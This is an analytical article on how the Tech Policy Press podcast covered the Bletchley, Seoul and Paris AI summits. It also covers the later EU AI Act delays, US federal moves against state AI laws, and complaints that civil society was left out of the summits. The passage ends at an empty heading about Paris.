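# The Tech Policy Press podcast on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

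## The three summits and what the podcast broadcast about them

The Tech Policy Press Podcast is a weekly programme about technology and democracy. Its nonprofit publisher, Tech Policy Press, also runs news, analysis and opinion on its website. Justin Hendrix, the editor and chief executive, hosts most episodes. He previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist.

Between November 2023 and February 2025, while the podcast was running, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Ministers and heads of government met company executives, researchers and some civil society groups (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and research charities). The podcast devoted one episode to Paris, and its episode lists include none on Bletchley or Seoul.

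In 2023 the programme was called Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, and older listings use that name. New episodes still usually come out on Sundays, and most run between 33 and 47 minutes. Guests have typically just published a book or a report, or are following a court case or a bill.

### From "Safety" to "Action"

The United Kingdom convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The scope was deliberately narrow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the government had precisely defined the scope as the safety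 of adaptable, broad-purpose models at the research frontier.

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes the original plan as a "mini virtual summit" to monitor progress on the principles agreed at Bletchley, with a fuller meeting in France that autumn. The May event was officially called the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "Safety", and the hosts made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety.

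France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, later than planned, with India as co-chair. In *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit*, Hendrix (2025) lists five main themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, culture and innovation, trust and openness, and global AI governance.

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, recalls in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) writing after Paris that the event's structure, focus and even its new name signalled an intentional move away from safety and regulation and towards innovation and use. A guest on Interpreting India, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, attended all the summits and describes a similar shift with less disapproval. The guest says Bletchley put AI on the world's agenda, Seoul formally brought in the private sector, and Paris turned towards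 economic opportunity, partly because Europeans had tired of being seen only as regulators.

The list of themes also suggests that the agenda widened as it turned towards growth, so "from safety to innovation" describes only part of the change. Public interest AI and the future of work are not deregulatory subjects, and neither was in Bletchley's brief as the UK defined it.

### The broadcast record

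The table lists the podcast's one summit episode and the AI episodes closest in date or subject to the first two summits.

| Date | Episode | Length | Guests or speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Oct 2023 | The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations | 25 min | Connor Dunlop | Last round of talks on the EU's AI law |
| 5 Nov 2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Your Voice | 40 min | Wiebke Hutiri | Bias in voice technology |
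| 19 Nov 2023 | AI and Harms to Artists and Creators | 36 min | Liz Pelly, Ashley Irwin, Jen Jacobsen | Copyright and creative work |
| 26 Nov 2023 | The Saga at OpenAI: Lessons for Policymakers | 30 min | Karen Hao | OpenAI's leadership crisis |
| 10 Dec 2023 | Europe Advances Its AI Act | 27 min | Luca Bertuzzi | Political agreement on the EU law |
| 24 Dec 2023 | An FDA for AI? | 34 min | Merlin Stein, Connor Dunlop | Drug regulation as a model for AI |
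| 4 May 2024 | Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power | 53 min | Jenna Burrell, Jacob Metcalf, Shazeda Ahmed, Émile P. Torres | Power in AI research, including the culture of AI safety |
| 19 May 2024 | Prioritizing Civil Rights in US AI Policy | 35 min | Claudia Ruiz, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer | The US Senate's AI roadmap |
| 26 May 2024 | Shadow Report on AI Addresses What the US Senate Missed | 38 min | Sarah West, Nasser Eledroos, Paramita Shah, Cynthia Conti-Cook | Criticism of the Senate roadmap |
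| 16 Feb 2025 | Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit | 23 min | Summit leaders and Washington policy specialists | The Paris summit |

### Bletchley: no episode found

The summit closed on a Thursday. The following Sunday's guest was Wiebke Hutiri, who researches bias in voice recognition. In the list that Tech Policy Press supplies to podcast directories, no later episode up to 7 January 2024 mentions Bletchley in its title or description. None of the episodes from October, when the summit was already in the news, does either.

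Such an episode could still exist, because some of the directories' lists must be incomplete. One directory listed 309 episodes in May 2026 and another listed 404 in early September, and the podcast publishes too slowly to have added 95 in under four months. But the list for the Bletchley period has an episode for every Sunday from October to early January, so a missing Bletchley episode would have to be an extra one in a week that already had its regular programme. That seems unlikely, although guests may well have mentioned the summit while discussing something else.

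Two of the episodes covered subjects close to the Bletchley summit's. On 25 June 2023, more than four months before the summit, the podcast ran a 47-minute discussion called "Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence". It started from proposals for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, raised the idea again at Bletchley when he called for an AI organisation under the United Nations, according to CSIS. "An FDA for AI?" (Tech Policy Press, 2023), released seven weeks after the summit, was about how the American system for approving medicines might apply to general purpose AI. Its guests had written a report on that question for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Neither episode's description mentions the summit.

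Other podcasts did cover it. Chatham House's *Can world leaders regulate AI before it's too late?* (2023) came out the day after the summit ended, with the Financial Times journalist Lucy Fisher and two of the think tank's experts, Olivia O'Sullivan and Alex Krasodomski. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, interviewed its own policy director in *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit* (2023). The first twelve minutes deal with the summit, before the conversation moves on to regulation and weapons.

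The podcast may have skipped Bletchley because it was more interested in binding law, though this is only a guess based on its choice of episodes. In those months Hendrix kept returning to the subject, above all to the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The description of the 1 October episode contrasts the European negotiators with US senators "posing for pictures with the CEOs of AI companies". A summit that produced a voluntary declaration may have looked like more of the same. The podcast's lists show no guest assessing at the time what Bletchley achieved or missed.

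### Seoul: a different report in the same week

The list again has an episode for every Sunday from May to late August 2024, and again none of the titles or descriptions mentions the Seoul summit. An episode about AI policy that the podcast broadcast four days after the summit ended could be mistaken for coverage of it, but the guests were complaining about a closed-door process in the US Senate.

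On 15 May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. (The description of the later episode dates the roadmap to 17 May, but Hendrix recorded an interview about it within hours of its release on the 15th.) That first interview, with Claudia Ruiz of the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS and Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, went out on 19 May. It covered both the good and the bad in the roadmap.

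Many outside groups were harsher. Within days a number of nonprofit and academic organisations had published what they called a "shadow report", an unofficial document meant to stand beside the official one as a complement or a rebuttal. According to Tech Policy Press, it gathers a bibliography of research and proposals from civil society and universities, and takes up several issues that the senators had largely passed over. Hendrix interviewed four of its authors for the episode of 26 May:

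- Sarah West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry
- Nasser Eledroos, technology policy lead at the racial justice group Color of Change
- Paramita Shah, who heads Just Futures Law
- Cynthia Conti-Cook, who leads research and policy work at the Surveillance Resistance Lab

All of this concerned domestic American policy. The complaint that officials had drafted AI policy without enough outside voices resembles complaints people made about the summits, but the episode's description gives no sign that the four guests discussed the Seoul summit.

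The podcast probably came closest to the summits' founding idea that spring in its 4 May episode, about a special issue of the journal First Monday. Some of the issue's papers examine the culture of AI safety research. Burrell and Metcalf, who introduced the issue, argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. This bears on who defines AI safety, and the episode came out more than two weeks before the Seoul summit.

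### Paris: one episode, and no interviews

Of the episodes in the lists, only the one from 16 February 2025 is about a summit. Directories give its title as "Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Summit", while the transcript on the publication's website has "AI Action Summit". The episode is 23 minutes long, compared with a median of 41 minutes for the podcast.

The episode also departs from the usual format, as it is a narrated montage in which Hendrix interviews nobody. It opens with a newsreel about the Paris Exhibition of 1937, then plays extracts from speeches at the summit by Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission vice president Henna Virkkunen and the US vice president JD Vance. The connecting argument is that Europe and the United States were moving apart on regulation even as most governments moved towards promoting AI.

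The second half comes from Washington, where Hendrix attended State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference, within hours of the summit's closing speeches. Hendrix recorded two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Edward Markey, and a panel on how the US should regulate AI. The panellists were Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Olivia Zhu, a former Biden administration official. They spoke on 11 February, the summit's second day. They were reacting to news from Paris, and their main subject was American policy. The only critic from outside government who speaks from Paris is Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, in a clip from Sky News.

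Bletchley appears once in the transcript, as the place where the series began "under the banner of AI safety". Seoul does not appear by name, although Hendrix calls Paris the third summit in the series.

### New Delhi: articles but no episode

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 February 2026. It was much larger than the previous three. Bansal (2026), in *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit*, reported more than 35,000 registrations from over 100 countries for the five-day event.

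The podcast's lists show no episode on the summit. On the Sunday after the summit opened, the podcast ran two episodes, one about people who earn money from fake protest videos on TikTok and one about a book on algorithms and citizenship. The next episode, on 28 February, covered the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Episode descriptions through March 2026 do not mention the summit either. From April onwards the list gives only titles, so a later episode could easily discuss the summit without the list showing it. The list also gives only the title of a 2026 episode called "Taking Stock of the UK Tech Policy 'Muddle'", which might well look back at Bletchley.

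Tech Policy Press gave the Indian summit a good deal of written coverage. Besides Bansal's news report and Sinha's essay, it ran a sharply critical piece by the lawyer Apar Gupta, *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), which begins with the eviction of homeless people from a road leading to the venue. For Paris, too, Hendrix credits the idea of a shift away from safety to several contributors who had already written about it for the site. The publication followed the summits mostly in writing, so judging by the podcast alone would underrate its interest in them.

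The Paris episode is good evidence of what Jain, Chilson and Zhu thought on the day they spoke, before hindsight could change their opinions. It cannot show how common their views were. Hendrix drew the discussion from one Washington conference, whose organisers had chosen the speakers. Apart from the leaders on stage, the episode includes nobody speaking for India, Africa or a trade union. Anyone recorded on 11 February 2025 also could not have known whether the summit would change what governments and companies did. Judging that requires official documents and knowledge of what happened in the following months.

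## The Paris episode: what leaders and Washington policy specialists said

In the Paris episode, Hendrix argues that most governments, including Europe's, were moving away from restricting AI, and also that Europe and America were drifting apart. These claims are in slight tension, because the first implies that Europe was moving in America's direction. Both can be true if Europe started out much stricter and the new US administration was moving faster in the same direction, and the speeches in the episode mostly fit that reading.

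Eleven people speak besides Hendrix and the newsreel announcer.

| Speaker | Role | Where | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | President of France | Paris summit | AI is a matter of sovereignty, and choices and investment must speed up |
| Narendra Modi | Prime minister of India | Paris summit | Governance should promote innovation as well as manage risk |
| Henna Virkkunen | European Commission executive vice president | Paris summit | EU digital laws protect people, but businesses face too much bureaucracy |
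| Ursula von der Leyen | European Commission president | Paris summit | Keep the AI Act, cut red tape, invest heavily |
| JD Vance | US vice president | Paris summit | Restricting AI now would be a mistake |
| Jay Obernolte | Republican congressman | State of the Net, Washington | Existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field |
| Edward Markey | Democratic senator | State of the Net, Washington | Technology companies are too close to the president |
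| Samir Jain | Center for Democracy and Technology | State of the Net, Washington | States are right to act while Congress does not |
| Olivia Zhu | Former Biden administration official | State of the Net, Washington | Compliance is costly, and 50 sets of state rules would be worse |
| Neil Chilson | Abundance Institute | State of the Net, Washington | Companies will resist EU rules, and Europe is having doubts |
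| Meredith Whittaker | President of Signal | Summit sidelines, to Sky News | The public should demand access and proof, not rhetoric |

### The case from the speeches

Macron's and Modi's remarks are the weaker evidence for the thesis. Macron spoke of "acceleration of choices, and of investments" and said France had decided to compete, but in that extract he doesn't mention loosening any rule. In a second extract, near the end, he argues for fair access to AI across continents and generations, which has little to do with the choice between regulation and innovation. Modi is heard for only one sentence, in which he says that governance is *also* about promoting innovation, and few supporters of regulation would object to that.

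The two Commission speakers matter more, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act and would help to enforce it. Virkkunen began by defending European law, naming the AI Act alongside the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition among large platforms. She then acknowledged that start-ups, smaller companies and industry had criticised the EU for its administrative burden, and that the Commission had to take them seriously. Von der Leyen, more briefly, said the AI Act was good for business because it gave 450 million people one set of rules instead of 27, but added that "we have to cut red tape and we will."

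Von der Leyen also announced that a Commission programme called InvestAI would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that the European AI Champions Initiative had pledged from investors and industry. Private pledges therefore made up three quarters of the €200 billion headline figure, which von der Leyen described as an aim.

Vance rejected the idea of a balance. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already in the lead and paralyse a promising technology. He also criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers privacy. He said that under the GDPR small firms must pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and that some have simply blocked European users. Vance does not name the AI Act in the extracts, although the Washington panel spent much of its time on it.

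Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI who took part in events in Paris that week, came to a similar view. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Reich describes a major shift "away from AI risk and safety to AI opportunity and national self-interest". Reich offers something that Hendrix does not, an explanation, and finds three causes:

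- France wanted to show that Europe could do more than regulate American companies.
- Supporters of open-source AI had steered the discussion away from closed systems.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek had just matched leading models at a fraction of the cost, which sharpened the sense of a race.

Reich also quotes the most direct evidence of the shift, a line from Vance's speech that Hendrix left out: "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days, which Reich takes as a further sign of the shift. Hendrix and Reich were listening to the same speeches, so their agreement is not strong independent confirmation.

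Hendrix mostly reports the change, while Reich calls it a "dangerous myopia" and points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning that radically transformative AI was near. Reich also answers Vance's point about incumbents, saying that DeepSeek's success disproves the idea that safety advocacy merely protects big companies. That seems too quick, because DeepSeek caught up without having to meet the kind of safety rules Vance was attacking, so its success is little evidence of how such rules would affect newcomers.

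Nobody in the episode argues for or against the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a gap, since that possibility was the main reason for holding the first summit. Listeners learn that leaders were turning away from safety but don't hear the case for focusing on it. Whittaker and Markey, the sharpest critics in the episode, talk about corporate power.

Safety was still discussed in Paris. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the same institute, told Stanford HAI that the side events showed safety research was becoming deeper and more diverse, with serious attention to present-day harms. Hendrix's clips come almost entirely from the main stage, so they show what heads of government wanted to be seen saying and much less of what the researchers in town were discussing.

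### The Paris statement and who signed it

The summit's closing text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, and environmental sustainability. The signatories also announced a platform and incubator for public interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory to study AI's energy use.

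The word "safety" appears several times in the statement, mostly in lists of adjectives. In the paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They add no new safety measure. This supports Hendrix's thesis better than some of the clips do, though Hendrix does not quote the statement.

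The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member governments approved the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") on 6 February. That was four days before the summit opened, so much of the bargaining must have taken place before the speeches.

Hendrix says that "more than 70 other nations" signed, including the EU, but that figure looks too high. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported 58 countries on the day.

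Some of the variation between reports may come from late signatures. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories. Neither report explains the figure of 70. One possible source is South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025), which counted "58 countries and 15 institutions", a total of 73. But that article also reports that China refused to sign, when China is on the list of signatories, so it is poor evidence. The error does not damage Hendrix's argument, because a large majority of the governments with a say in AI policy signed and two important ones did not.

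The episode gives no reasons for the two refusals. The US did not immediately explain its own, according to Pineau and colleagues, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said only that the UK would sign what was in its national interest. A British government spokesperson was more specific, telling HRD that the text offered too little of practical use and little on global governance. Taken at face value, this objection is nearly the opposite of Vance's view that governments were being too cautious. Listeners who hear that "the US and UK" stayed out could easily assume they did so together and for the same reason.

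### The argument in Washington

The panel at State of the Net discussed the division Vance had just described. Jain asked, without offering a prediction, whether other countries would follow the Trump administration or whether the US would go "off in one direction" while Europe and others kept emphasizing safety and some basic regulation.

Zhu and Chilson both thought European rules were expensive, but they disagreed about how companies would respond. Zhu, who had worked at Microsoft Research and Amazon, was managing software teams when the GDPR came in. Lawyers had to turn the law into requirements before engineers could start, and some engineers worked on it almost full-time. Zhu expected companies to treat the AI Act just as seriously.

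Chilson expected companies to put up more of a fight this time. Chilson argued that they had spent heavily on the GDPR, believing this would keep them on good terms with the EU, and then received enormous fines anyway. Now they were already holding AI products back from Europe and publicly blaming regulation, and they had an ally in the White House. Chilson added that lawmakers had understood online privacy much better when they passed the GDPR than they understood AI governance when they passed the AI Act. Jain thought the fight would move to implementation and enforcement, because the European laws were written in such general terms.

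No European spoke in the portions of this exchange that Hendrix broadcast. Zhu and Chilson criticised the AI Act, and Jain described the coming dispute without really defending the law. The episode's best case for the Act is therefore von der Leyen's single sentence about replacing 27 sets of rules.

That matters most for Obernolte's claim about the EU, which goes unanswered. While describing a House task force report that favoured leaving AI to existing regulators, he said the EU was creating "a nearly universal licensing requirement for anything but the lowest risk use cases" and a new bureaucracy to set the tests.

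The text of the AI Act does not support this. As adopted in 2024, the Act bans a short list of practices (Article 5) and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are certain systems in already regulated products and those for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing (Article 6 and Annex III). Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to disclosure requirements. The Act imposes separate obligations on developers of general-purpose models and almost none on much ordinary software.

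Even a high-risk system does not need a licence. Before putting one on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, Article 43 lets providers do this themselves. Independent assessors check some biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers must also register most of the listed systems in an EU database, but registering a system does not mean it has been approved.

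Obernolte's criticism of bureaucracy was better supported. The Act relies on new technical standards and gives work to a new AI Office inside the Commission. But "nearly universal licensing" makes the system sound something like the approval of medicines, when it consists largely of self-assessment for a limited set of uses.

The panellists also disagreed about AI laws in American states. Chilson thought laws against specific harms, such as non-consensual pornographic deepfakes, made some sense, but Hendrix reports that Chilson found others premature. Jain agreed about deepfakes but also wanted laws to address companies' use of AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, often without telling applicants and possibly with a bias against some groups. Colorado had passed a broad law on such decisions in 2024, and Jain thought someone had to step in while Congress did nothing.

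Zhu accepted that the states were responding to real harms but feared a patchwork in which a company might have to study 10, 20 or 50 frameworks. Each state would also have to enforce its own, and state governments are short of people with technical knowledge of AI.

Chilson said there were well over 300 state AI bills in the sessions then under way and "over a thousand" in the previous one. The Next Web (2026) gives a lower count for the earlier session, with 635 bills in 2024, rising to 1,208 in 2025. Trackers define an AI bill differently, so Chilson may have been using a broader count.

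### Europe delays its rules

Von der Leyen's promise to cut red tape turned into legislation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. That was less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start.

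Those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, a delay of two years.

This supports fairly well Chilson's claim that Europeans were starting to question their approach. Jain correctly expected a struggle after the Act passed, although lawmakers went further than adjusting its enforcement and reopened the text. Zhu's forecast of costly, diligent compliance is still untested for high-risk systems because the rules for them do not yet apply.

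Who caused the delay is less clear. Vance and American companies were pressing for change, but so were the European start-ups and manufacturers that Virkkunen mentioned in Paris, and the timing fits either explanation. The amendments also tighten the Act in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they add prohibited categories of AI and expand the AI Office's role in enforcement. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its risk-based approach.

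### Washington turns on the states

Zhu's worry about a patchwork soon became an argument for much more aggressive measures. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). An attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

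The order opens with a complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", and it singles out Colorado's law, claiming that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. Zhu had wanted consistent federal policy to fill a vacuum. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passed one, action against the states. The order has several parts:

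- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on it could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
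- White House advisers were to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state laws, but leaving alone those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

Hendrix returned to the subject three days later in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025). His guest was Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University who had just written an article for the site predicting that the order would have no chance in court.

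The administration carried it out unevenly. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the Commerce Department's list, its broadband rules and the FTC's guidance were all more than a month overdue. The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July and asked for public comments. Moriarty, a lawyer who had advised a previous FTC chair, found almost no argument in the statement for overriding any state law, because a company could obey the original Colorado law and disclose that it was doing so.

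By then that law had been repealed. The AI company xAI had sued over it on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original never took effect. The federal intervention came about three weeks before the repeal, but this does not prove that it led to the repeal.

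Jain had given two reasons for supporting Colorado's original AI Act, secrecy and bias, and the new law addresses secrecy better than bias. It still requires transparency, disclosure and record-keeping for automated tools that influence important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Moriarty says bias is now judged under existing civil rights law.

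The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Business groups still think the date is too soon. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, for at least twelve months after it publishes the final rules.

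The federal government has also opposed the narrow kind of law that Chilson was willing to accept. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

American states have continued to pass AI laws despite this. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026. The Next Web reports 145 enacted in 2025. Not all of these laws restrict AI, but the numbers suggest that Hendrix's picture of a general move away from restriction fits national governments better than it fits American states.

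Obernolte has meanwhile tried to settle the question in Congress. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

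## Complaints that industry set the agenda and civil society was left out

Neither Meredith Whittaker nor Edward Markey complains in the Paris episode that the summit shut anyone out, and Hendrix lists NGOs and members of civil society among those who gathered there. In the Sky News clip, Whittaker objects that a handful of companies still control AI, and that AI's dependence on data creates a "hunger" for people's private information. She thinks it absurd to trust rhetoric when the public could demand access, "receipts" and "verified, democratically governed systems". Markey talks about Washington, complaining that technology "oligarchs" sat in front of Donald Trump's cabinet at the inauguration. He calls the result a "Muskocracy" and warns that AI will further concentrate an industry the government has failed to regulate for over a decade.

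The complaint about exclusion comes mostly from articles and statements by people who attended the summits. Many of them work for advocacy groups, so they have a stake in being invited. Some of the same names also recur from one summit to the next, so the accounts are not all independent of one another.

Critics often merge three claims: that governments invited few civil society groups, that the groups who came had little influence, and that companies shaped the agenda. Attendance figures can test only the first. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list the organisations at the first two summits. For Paris and New Delhi, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives headcounts without a breakdown.

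| Summit | Industry bodies | Academic and civil society bodies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 40 | 46 | About 150 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 18 | 9 | No figure |
| Paris, 2025 | No breakdown | No breakdown | Over 1,000 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No breakdown | No breakdown | 600,000 recorded |

### Bletchley: the guest list and the distant risks

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and objected to its focus on "remote 'existential risks'" from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". They wanted governments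 to deal with harms people were already suffering, such as being fired by an algorithm, profiled by postcode when applying for a loan, or subjected to discredited predictive policing.

In *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, a PoliticsHome article published after the summit, Amnesty International's David Nolan and Hajira Maryam said that the guest list "overwhelmingly" consisted of a narrow section of the AI industry and that no human rights groups were present.

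The official list does not support the word "overwhelmingly", because academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumber those from industry. It includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both campaign on rights, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an intergovernmental body. It also includes two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

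However, the "academia and civil society" category is broad. At least 17 of the 46 bodies are universities or parts of universities, one is a British government research funder, and one, Cohere for AI, was an AI company's research lab. The list includes no trade unions, which supports the claim by the TUC's Kate Bell that unions had been "denied proper representation".

A list of organisations also doesn't show who attended which sessions. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* essay, published a month before the Indian summit, describes the second day of each summit as closed talks between governments and industry, with only a tiny minority from civil society.

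Twelve of the civil society participants at Bletchley published a joint statement, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They wrote that organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and that they could not speak for the communities affected by AI. They also wanted safety research to be independent of industry. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the complaints did not come only from people who saw such risks as a distraction.

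Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said the guest list was short because the venue was small and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he expected a rough four-way split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The meeting evidently grew, since the final list names 120 organisations and governments, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* puts attendance at about 150.

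The Oxford academics in that collection have less at stake in an invitation than the campaigners, and they disagreed with each other. Ciaran Martin thought the realistic alternative to Bletchley was "nothing at all", though he too wanted a broader conversation that the technology giants could not capture. Brent Mittelstadt objected that the government was ignoring a decade of research on the harms of existing systems by choosing frontier AI. Carissa Véliz wanted technology executives to be less prominent because they have a financial conflict of interest.

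Some evidence suggests that the few critics in the room at Bletchley made a difference. Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the protest letter. In Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, published after the Indian summit, Tennison called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but said that civil society's influence was visible in the chair's summary. She also thought Bletchley had come closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments. Because she had campaigned against the guest list, her account is better evidence than the government's own praise for an "unprecedented range of attendees", in a statement published by UK Parliament.

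The case that companies set Bletchley's agenda is weaker. The critics infer it from the fact that executives had been warning about catastrophic risk before the government held a summit on it, but none of them shows that companies chose the subject. Nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute were giving similar warnings, and the government may have listened to them. The companies would have had to attend anyway, because they held the models under discussion.

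### Seoul: fewer places and a wider set of risks

Industry bodies outnumbered academic and civil society bodies by two to one in Seoul. Of the nine on the academic and civil society list, four were universities or research institutes. The other five were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence. The hosts had planned a small, partly virtual event, which explains some of the drop. The drop is still hard to reconcile with the Seoul Declaration, in which governments promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders.

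In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the lack of unions and civil society had been a big criticism of Bletchley and had "not necessarily been remedied". He was also worried about the new AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, because civil society had had little contact with their leaders and little presence on their boards.

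Davies argued that industry could come to write the rules without controlling any guest list, because companies can walk away from a voluntary system and so have the leverage. On this account, inviting more charities would not solve the problem. Medicines regulators, by contrast, can keep a product off the market, so drug companies negotiate on the regulator's terms. If governments wait too long to take similar powers over AI, Davies said, they will inherit rules that industry has largely set.

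Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data described a slower process, in which companies influence what AI researchers study and who becomes an expert because they fund much academic research and own the computing power it needs. Safety institutes then recruit from these experts. He called this an "insidious and pervasive form of [regulatory] capture". His account is plausible, but he gave no figures for the share of the institutes' staff or research that came from industry.

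Cantwell-Corn was happier about the choice of risks. He thought the discussion had widened beyond speculation to include known harms, and pointed to new British grants for research on "systemic" risks. He hoped this research would cover work, public services and market concentration. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute on summit matters, refused to rank present and future risks and said governments should discuss all of them seriously. Bello agreed that the voluntary commitments involved some regulatory capture, but praised the summits as one of the few places where the United States and China discussed AI safety together.

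### Paris: a bigger tent with a closed second day

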